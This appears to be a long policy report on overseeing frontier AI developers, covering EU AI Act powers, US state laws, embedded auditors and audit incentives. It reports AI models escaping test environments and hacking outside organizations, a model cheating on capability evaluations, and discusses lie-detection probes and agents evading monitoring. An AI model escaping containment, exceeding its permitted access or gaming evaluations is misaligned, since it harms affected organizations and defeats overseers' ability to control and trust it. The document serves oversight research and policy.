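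All three cases became famous, and this distorts the comparison. Volkswagen's fraud became a scandal because somebody measured its cars on the road, so the successful episodes include an independent signal partly because such signals bring cases to light. The comparison omits frauds that never came to light, so it can't show how often leverage fails.

These cases also leave out quiet successes. When a manufacturer finds and corrects a fault after a stern letter from its regulator, the matter seldom leads to a congressional hearing. If the lid at Davis-Besse had been sound, the February date would have looked like sensible flexibility, and no one would have investigated how the staff chose it.

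## Legal powers over AI developers since 2025

California could keep Volkswagen's new diesels off the market by not issuing a certificate. The European Union has no such power over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies build into chatbots, agents and other products, because developers can release them without approval. Instead, the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages, lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, question and penalize developers and test their models.

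The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out the main duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. According to Nemko Digital, part of a testing and certification company, this includes evaluating their models, reporting serious incidents and protecting them with adequate cybersecurity.

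### The ladder in the AI Act

The AI Act's powers over model providers escalate in steps, much like the enforcement pyramid, starting with a request for information. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a provider has to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. A provider remains responsible for answers its lawyers submit on its behalf. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request.

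EU law often distinguishes a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, from a request made by decision, which it must answer. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, introduced this distinction for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Under the new Article 75a, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a reply to a simple request from the AI Office must still be correct and not misleading. If the AI Office makes a request by decision, the company can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Office can also impose penalty payments that continue until the company complies.

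Article 91 covers the models themselves and makes no such distinction. It obliges the provider to supply the information, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office titled its first letters to model providers "Simple request for information". Given the wording of Article 91, providers probably still had to reply. A law firm's article on Mondaq also describes the requests as legally binding.

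Article 92 allows direct verification. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the provider's answers are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, without having to ask for documents first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Under the Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. It may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs, and can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider turn off any logging that would record the tests. A provider that could read the test questions might train its model to do well on them, much as Volkswagen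 wrote software for the published sequence of speeds used in emissions tests.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider or any other provider in at least the previous twelve months. The provider can object that an expert is not independent but has no say in the choice, which avoids one cause of the false audits in Gujarat. An evaluator has to know that a model exists before asking to test it. Providers must therefore notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's answers to common questions about the Act.

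Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to meet its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before it can ask for measures against a systemic risk, its own evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern", so its leverage over a model's safety depends on its ability to test the model. As written, this condition does not apply to restricting or withdrawing a model, although any such step must be necessary and appropriate. If a provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

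Fines under Article 101 of the EU AI Act can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. It also gives a lower limit of 1 percent for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 sets the same limit for these failures as for breaking the Act's other rules.

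Applying the same maximum fine to every violation has a drawback. The Livernois and McKenna model of unreported breakdowns suggests fining a firm more for hiding a breach than for the breach itself. A provider that expects the maximum fine for a serious breach has little reason to confess, unless the Commission would fine it again for lying. The Commission can still fine breaches and concealment differently, since it doesn't have to impose the maximum.

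Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The provider can keep selling its model in the meantime, as FirstEnergy kept selling electricity while it negotiated over Davis-Besse. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health.

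### From dialogue to formal questions

The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. During that year the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach as very cooperative. Many of the largest developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

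Christoph notes that the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in companies that sign, and send more frequent and detailed requests for information to those that don't. This resembles Harrington's two groups, except that a company can get into the better one by signing instead of by passing an inspection.

Sources give different dates for the first formal requests. The law firm's article gives August 29, 2026, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that, according to a Commission spokesman, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mätzler's date of August 24 is consistent with that report. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, which AFP's *EU questions dozens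 of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the weekend of August 29 and 30.

The law firm describes two sets of requests. One asked how providers protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how providers monitor use after release. Nemko Digital adds that the questions covered how much access outside evaluators get and whether the company acts on their recommendations. The other set went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the dialogues, and asked how they comply with copyright rules. The law firm gives the figure of more than 30 companies only for this second set, while Borak gives it for all the requests.

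The security questions are mainly about the firm's own checks. An official can learn from the answers whether a developer has outside evaluators and listens to them, much as the FAA tries to find out which engineers it can trust. The answers also give the AI Office specific claims that it can later test, but they do not show whether the model is safe.

Two summer incidents led to more pointed questions. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a faulty setup at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had given the model a real internet connection, and the attacks used fairly simple methods such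 as exploiting weak passwords.

The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected organizations in the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that the AI Office sent each company two requests and received the replies on November 24. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

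So far the Commission has reacted to incidents that it did not discover itself. The companies disclosed them, but the organizations that the models hacked could have done so too, which limited what either company could gain by keeping quiet. If a model evaded its developer's controls but stayed on the company's own computers, no outside victim could report it.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act exempts some research and development before a product goes on the market, and the hacks happened during testing. But Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them, and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the hacks as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption applies, the Commission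 will have strong powers over released models but much weaker ones over laboratory work, where both companies' incidents began.

### Who would check the answers

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares. In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that more than 40 people worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding another 38 people, but Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

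The two teams had 72 people in total and sent requests to more than 30 companies, so they had fewer than two and a half people per company even if they did no other work. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The small effect of the randomly assigned inspections in Gujarat supports this advice. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

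More staff would not necessarily help the AI Office find more problems. The EPA's vehicle emissions office was more than twice the size of the whole AI Office and still missed Volkswagen's cheating, because its tests were predictable. The AI Office most needs its own tests that providers cannot prepare for. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relies on a report by the German technology site Heise, says that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to depend on what providers tell it. In September the Commission was still working on them and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic.

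The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had held its first meeting by early August. The panel can trigger an evaluation and ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying the safety of AI systems, advises the office on testing as its lead scientific adviser. These appointments should help the office recognize a bad answer, even if advisers cannot do much of the day-to-day checking.

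Employees are another source of information. The AI Office has a whistleblower tool through which people who work with AI providers can confidentially report possible violations, and a separate channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. The FDA learned more about tobacco from insiders than from its laboratory, and a tip can also help a small staff decide which model to examine or what to ask under Article 91. But the tool only helps if employees know about a problem and dare to report it, and many at Boeing doubted they could do so without retaliation.

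Fortune reports that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, but the law firm's article describes this power only for inspections of AI systems, under Article 75a. Article 92 provides for access to a model and does not mention interviews, so officials investigating only a model may have to rely on written answers from the company.

### Early penalties or patient dialogue

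Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups, including SaferAI, wrote to the Commission's leaders urging them to use the powers with confidence. Soares quotes their argument that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Christoph makes a similar argument from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms. Christoph thinks other platforms then took compliance more seriously, although none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph does not measure the change in the platforms' behavior.

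The best evidence for early penalties comes from American paper mills, where a fine deterred violations across the state, largely regardless of the fine's size, and formal notices did not. If AI developers react in the same way, the Commission could deter violations with a modest fine for a late or evasive answer, which it can establish without testing a model. But the mills had to report discharges that an inspector could sample. Developers might respond to a fine with prompt, seemingly complete answers that still leave out whatever officials could not check.

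The argument for dialogue is that the AI Office still has much to learn. It calls the technical dialogues its "first tool of choice" and plans to intensify them, keeping its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Officials who don't yet know which questions to ask need engineers who will talk freely, and the quarrel Michelle Pautz observed at the fuel depot shows how quickly a threat can end such conversations. A heavy fine for the July incidents could also discourage other developers from disclosing theirs. The Commission could reduce this risk by treating the incidents more leniently than any false or incomplete account of them.

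Dialogue fails if companies can prolong it without consequence. Christoph warns that if the first structured dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office does not want a confrontation. A deadline for each promise and an agreed way to test whether the company has kept it would help, because the Commission can then make a definite promise binding under Article 93 and enforce it.

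Political pressure from the United States is another reason for restraint. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. The Commission's threat of a large fine is less credible if the companies believe that US retaliation would deter Europe from imposing one. A company could then gain by waiting, even if its lawyers expect it to lose the case. Small fines for missed deadlines would be harder to present as an attack on American industry, which is another reason to start with them.

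### State laws and proposals in the United States

American states rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with the most computing power and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. They must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.

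The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue, compared with up to 3 percent under the AI Act, and the gap widens as companies grow. The state has no power to test a model. To prove a published statement false, it would probably need documents or testimony from inside the company, so the law's protection for employees who report dangers may matter more than the fine.

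The definition of an incident also limits what California learns. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a hack like the ones in July might go unreported as a loss of control. It could still qualify as an incident if the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it follows California's approach, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher penalty for repeat offenders is a limited form of targeted scrutiny, but it applies only to violations that the state discovers.

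Soares reports that in July 2026 members of Congress were proposing that developers build in a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk. A regulator would need to see the switch tested, because a company's assurance would not be enough to show that it worked.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further. It proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The table compares these plans with the laws already passed.

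| Law or proposal | What developers must report | Access for outside testers | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, answers to requests, serious incidents | Yes, up to the level of the company's employees | Withdrawal of the model, fines of up to 3 percent of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Risk framework, model reports, incidents, summaries of internal risks | None | $1 million per violation |
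| New York's RAISE Act | Risk framework, incidents | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Amodei's proposal | Risk assessments | Yes, including evaluators inside the company | Government power to block training |

A power to block training would give American officials something closer to the FDA's control over new drugs than anything in the state laws or the AI Act. It would also apply earlier, before a dangerous model existed. Officials would have to judge the danger of a model that nobody could yet test, so they would depend heavily on the developer's forecasts and on tests of its previous models.

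Amodei runs one of the companies that the law would cover. According to Axios in December 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable because large developers can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than new competitors can, but it is no reason to reject the inspections. They would be needed for the proposed waiting period because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when the model starts helping to build its successor. Without someone inside the laboratory, the government would have to rely on the company to report the date.

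## What external auditors of AI developers can use in place of legal powers

Outside evaluators have begun working inside AI laboratories without waiting for a law like the one Amodei proposes. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI firm owned by Accenture, as its first "embedded" evaluator, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. These are external auditors, outside bodies that assess a developer's claims, usually by agreement and without legal powers. Unlike the EU's AI Office, they can't fine a company that ignores their questions, and a company may not invite them back if they press too hard.

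### Working by invitation

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations of models since March 2023, twelve of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission. The early partnerships were informal pilots, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that no formal arrangement committed the companies to giving METR access.

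*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys outside assessment of AI developers as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access that any paying user has. A few got models early or had more access, under confidential contracts that varied. Evaluators usually tested a model once and seldom looked at how the company managed risk. When an assessment used non-public information, the developer had a large say in its timing, its scope and what was made public.

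External auditors can negotiate by contract for access they have no legal power to demand, as METR did when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning, supplied a version without the usual restrictions and answered a questionnaire. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR (2026) had an informal understanding that the team would check only for secrets, and states that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

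After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, had six days to investigate at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the team had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that they could study only one week of the two-month episode. The scope also excluded the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought was probably more important.

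The four agreements that OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026 allow longer visits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the terms, which differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
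|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks, no public results on models used only internally |
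| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some findings published |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the outside team and choose which staff they interview. thezvi observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Still, OpenAI signed voluntarily, and the scope of Apollo's work is much closer to the questions people worry about than a test of a finished model would be.

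Government testers depend on invitations too. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's, because the Trump administration for a time blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access. It lifted the block in October, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The American framework for reviewing models is voluntary, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see its details. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the American government's testing center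 to pause publication of its model reviews.

### Four levels of assurance

A statement that outsiders "assessed" a model could mean that they spent an afternoon testing a chatbot or four months examining the training data. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
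|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's statements, a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, with a wider range of systems and processes examined | Not yet feasible |
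| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic made the argument and METR criticized it, much as British nuclear regulators examine a safety case. The two higher levels need techniques that do not exist yet, such as ways to analyze very sensitive files without an outsider reading them.

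Several of the 48 people listed on *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organizations that would do the auditing, so they stand to gain if demand for audits grows. The paper's assurance levels are still useful because an auditor who has seen only what the company chose to show can decline to certify it above AAL-1. That matters only if someone cares about the level, and no law currently requires one.

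### Which access an audit needs

Developers resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, and auditors tend to ask for as much access as they can get. Goyal and colleagues measured how much this access helps. They simulated audits with a "probe", a small neural network trained to answer the auditor's question from whatever information the auditor has. They separately varied access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power, which they represented by the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times.

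A model passes an input through a series of hidden layers before it produces an output. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the output. The next level added a score or probability for that output, and each level after that added one more hidden layer, starting with the last and moving back toward the first.

One audit estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Access to the classifier's internals cut the error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the difference is a property of the outputs, so an auditor can measure it from outside with enough queries.

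Another audit tested whether a probe could detect a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input, a deception similar to Volkswagen's test mode. The probe's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored about 0.5 when it had only the model's final prediction, however many queries it made, and roughly 0.7 on average when it had access to the model's internals.

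The last audit tested whether a large language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues used four models and transcripts in which the model had been instructed to deceive or to be truthful. The table gives the average scores on the same scale.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

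A single hidden layer with 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts alone, and further layers added almost nothing. An auditor could therefore ask for access to one layer and forgo the others, which is a much easier request for a company to grant.

That bargain has a serious weakness, because a real auditor does not know beforehand what kind of lie to expect. When Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on kinds of lie they had not trained on, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind two of the models were no better than guessing. More transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of the lies it had seen. The first two audits also used tiny classifiers, and a cleverer method might get more out of the same access. So the numbers are a poor guide to how much access to demand from OpenAI or Anthropic, but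 they do show that the access needed depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not. An auditor looking for something hidden in a model should therefore press harder for access to its internals than one measuring bias.

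### The dispute over publication

Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reported in October that as of October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. One of them thought Anthropic's position had begun to shift by October 8.

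Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text, and said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

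Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators seems reasonable for protecting secrets, since a new firm has no record of keeping them. But it puts new evaluators on probation with the company they are supposed to judge, which gives them a reason to be agreeable in their first few reports.

The companies have real reasons to fear leaks. Embedded evaluators could carry a training method to a rival, and a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals. The companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity, with codenames for unreleased models. Financial auditors and penetration testers, who try to break into computer systems at the owner's request, routinely read secret files under similar rules.

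Deciding what to publish is hardest when the confidential information is also the evidence. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold, and that the published version should still give the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. This looks like the best available compromise because it lets the company correct facts and protect secrets without letting it soften a conclusion.

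Auditors' lack of formal rights is only part of the problem, because a developer can influence them without making threats. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI's feedback, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that, in making some judgment calls, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

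### Five kinds of pressure

The easiest thing an auditor can do is publish a list of what it asked for and did not get, which invites readers to infer that the missing information is unfavorable. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly allows this. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. Apollo's reports will also name the questions it could not assess. Pointing out missing data got METR and Redwood a more complete set of transcripts on their last visit.

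A developer can stay off a list of refused requests by keeping a subject out of the agreed scope, so the auditor never makes the request. It can also justify a refusal with a respectable reason. Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and a reader cannot easily tell a good reason from an excuse. Even an accurate list may not be enough to end refusals. For years before Congress threatened a trading ban, the PCAOB published the names of companies whose Chinese auditors it could not inspect, and the refusals continued.

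A financial auditor who cannot check part of a company's accounts can issue a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that part, or decline to give any opinion. In the United States, the SEC generally does not accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has qualified its opinion for lack of access, so a company that denies access usually cannot meet its filing requirements.

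METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol included a similar caveat. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. This model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR wrote that it did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement. But no one was going to reject a filing because of that caveat, and METR also concluded, partly from scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model fell below the company's critical threshold for AI that improves itself. A developer can quote the conclusion and leave out the caveat. It can also look for a more lenient evaluator, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent with standard terms.

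Security researchers often give a company a deadline to fix a flaw before they publish it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. If an auditor needs the company's consent to publish, the company can keep a finding secret by delaying. A deadline prevents this because the auditor publishes once it passes.

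An AI auditor can set a deadline for publishing the results of its own tests of a public model. It can do the same with information it learned under a confidentiality agreement only if the contract allows it, and the contracts Reuters described do not. A developer can also promise a fix shortly before the deadline and ask for more time, or release a new version and call the finding out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend stating the conditions under which every finding holds. An auditor who does this can tell readers whether the new version has changed any of those conditions.

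An auditor can also report a problem to someone with more power over the company. Under American law, an accountant who finds a serious illegal act at a listed company must tell the board if managers do not correct it. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it does not, the accountant must report to the SEC directly, even if the accountant also resigns. AI auditors have no such duty and usually no such right, although Brundage and colleagues want boards, and in some cases regulators, to receive unredacted reports.

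Whom an auditor should tell about a developer's refusal depends on what the auditor needs. A board can overrule the managers who refused, but directors may share the managers' hopes for the company, and some are managers themselves. A regulator can demand documents. The AI Office could include an auditor's unanswered question in a request for information, and California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what it called a loss of control, can ask a court for documents. Insurers can raise a premium or refuse cover. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, developed in the 1890s with the support of fire insurers. But Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers now exclude all harm from AI, which leaves them no reason to ask about it. Customers can make an audit a condition of purchase, as governments could when buying for health or defense. A developer can resist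 all of these pressures with a confidentiality clause that stops the auditor from telling outsiders or the developer's own board, or with a model so good that customers buy it regardless.

Finally, an auditor can resign and say why. In May 2011 Deloitte resigned as auditor of Longtop, a Chinese software company listed in New York. In its resignation letter, Deloitte described how Longtop's staff had interfered with its attempts to confirm the company's bank balances. The stock exchange delisted Longtop within months. American public companies that lose an auditor have four business days to report it, along with any disagreements, and the departing auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account.

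AI evaluators have no comparable protection. A developer whose auditor leaves can still release its model the next day, and may describe the departure as the end of a pilot, while the evaluator loses the access its research depends on. Departures would harm the developer more if evaluators agreed beforehand not to replace a colleague who withdrew over a refusal. The public letter on minimum conditions that evaluators issued in September 2026 could be a start. More than 200 researchers have signed it, and it calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

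### One refusal, worked through

Suppose a developer claims that none of its internal AI agents tried to evade monitoring in the past six months. Its monitors flagged 40,000 sessions, and staff judged them all harmless. The auditor asks to read 300 chosen at random. The developer refuses because the sessions contain customers' secrets, and offers 300 that it picked itself.

The difference between the two samples is large. If 1 percent of the flagged sessions were real attempts, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one with a probability of

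1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A sample picked by the developer may not contain what the auditor is looking for. If the developer offers one in place of what the auditor requested, the auditor should therefore turn it down, or read it and say that it proves little.

Before accusing anyone, the auditor can try to remove the excuse. It offers to read the sessions on a computer in the developer's office, after software has blanked out the customers' names, and to take no copies. This helps even if the developer refuses again. Suppose a well-informed reader thought at the outset that there was a 20 percent chance of real attempts in the logs. Developers with something to hide would refuse the original request 80 percent of the time, and those with nothing to hide 30 percent of the time, for honest reasons of privacy. The refusal raises the reader's estimate to

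(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40 percent

If only 5 percent of innocent developers would refuse the safer arrangement, a second refusal by itself would raise the estimate from 20 to 80 percent. These figures are invented, but whatever the exact numbers, a refusal is stronger evidence when the auditor has left the developer fewer good reasons for it.

The developer refuses again. The auditor records both requests in its draft report, with their dates and the developer's reasons for refusing, and sends the developer the draft. The auditor approves the claims about testing and training, which it could check, and gives no opinion on the claim about internal use. It says it will publish the report in 30 days. Until then, the developer may correct mistakes, mark secrets or provide the sessions.

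When an auditor requests logs and the developer's lawyers reply that even the existence of the request is confidential, the auditor's options depend on its contract. If the contract lets it list refused requests, it can disregard the lawyers' claim. Otherwise, it can still write to the board's safety committee, provided the contract treats directors as part of the company. It can also refuse to let the developer use its name, unless it has already given permission. If the contract allows referral to regulators and the developer sells its model in Europe, the auditor can send its unanswered request to the EU's AI Office, which can demand the logs and fine the developer for not complying.

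Suppose the board does nothing and the AI Office is too busy to act. The auditor publishes on the thirtieth day, and withdraws if the developer has tried to prevent publication. The developer may lose a few careful customers, or none. By then the auditor has used every kind of pressure it has without reading a single session. It does not know whether any agent tried to evade monitoring, and can only give the public an accurate account of what it was unable to check.

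The auditor should therefore negotiate access and publication terms before it starts work, while the developer still wants to announce the audit. Once work begins, the developer already has the benefit of having invited an auditor.

### Paying auditors to look hard

The refusal described above depends on the auditor wanting to know the answer. Auditors who depend on developers for their income may prefer not to know, like the auditors in Gujarat whom the plants chose and paid. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how a government could use rewards to get private auditors to investigate.

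In one model, AI companies race each other and can either be careful or cut corners, which is faster but risks disaster. Auditors can work hard to detect unsafe work or do a cursory job, and some companies are careful only if their auditor is thorough. Companies and auditors copy their more successful peers rather than calculate the best strategy in advance, so strategies spread or die out as they would in evolution.

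Bova and colleagues find that paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch tends to fail, because companies learn to behave when their auditor is good. Good auditors then catch nobody, earn no bounties and are outcompeted by cheap ones. The researchers instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every auditor unless it discovers that the auditor missed something it should have caught.

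Suppose, using numbers that are not from the model, that careful work costs an auditor 10 more than careless work, and that companies cut corners if their auditor is careless and behave if it is careful. With a bounty of 30, a careful auditor earns nothing because its clients all behave, so it is 10 worse off. If auditors instead receive a steady payment of 30 that the government withdraws after a missed failure, a careless auditor's expected loss is 30 times the chance that the government finds out. Careful work is then more profitable if that chance is above one in three.

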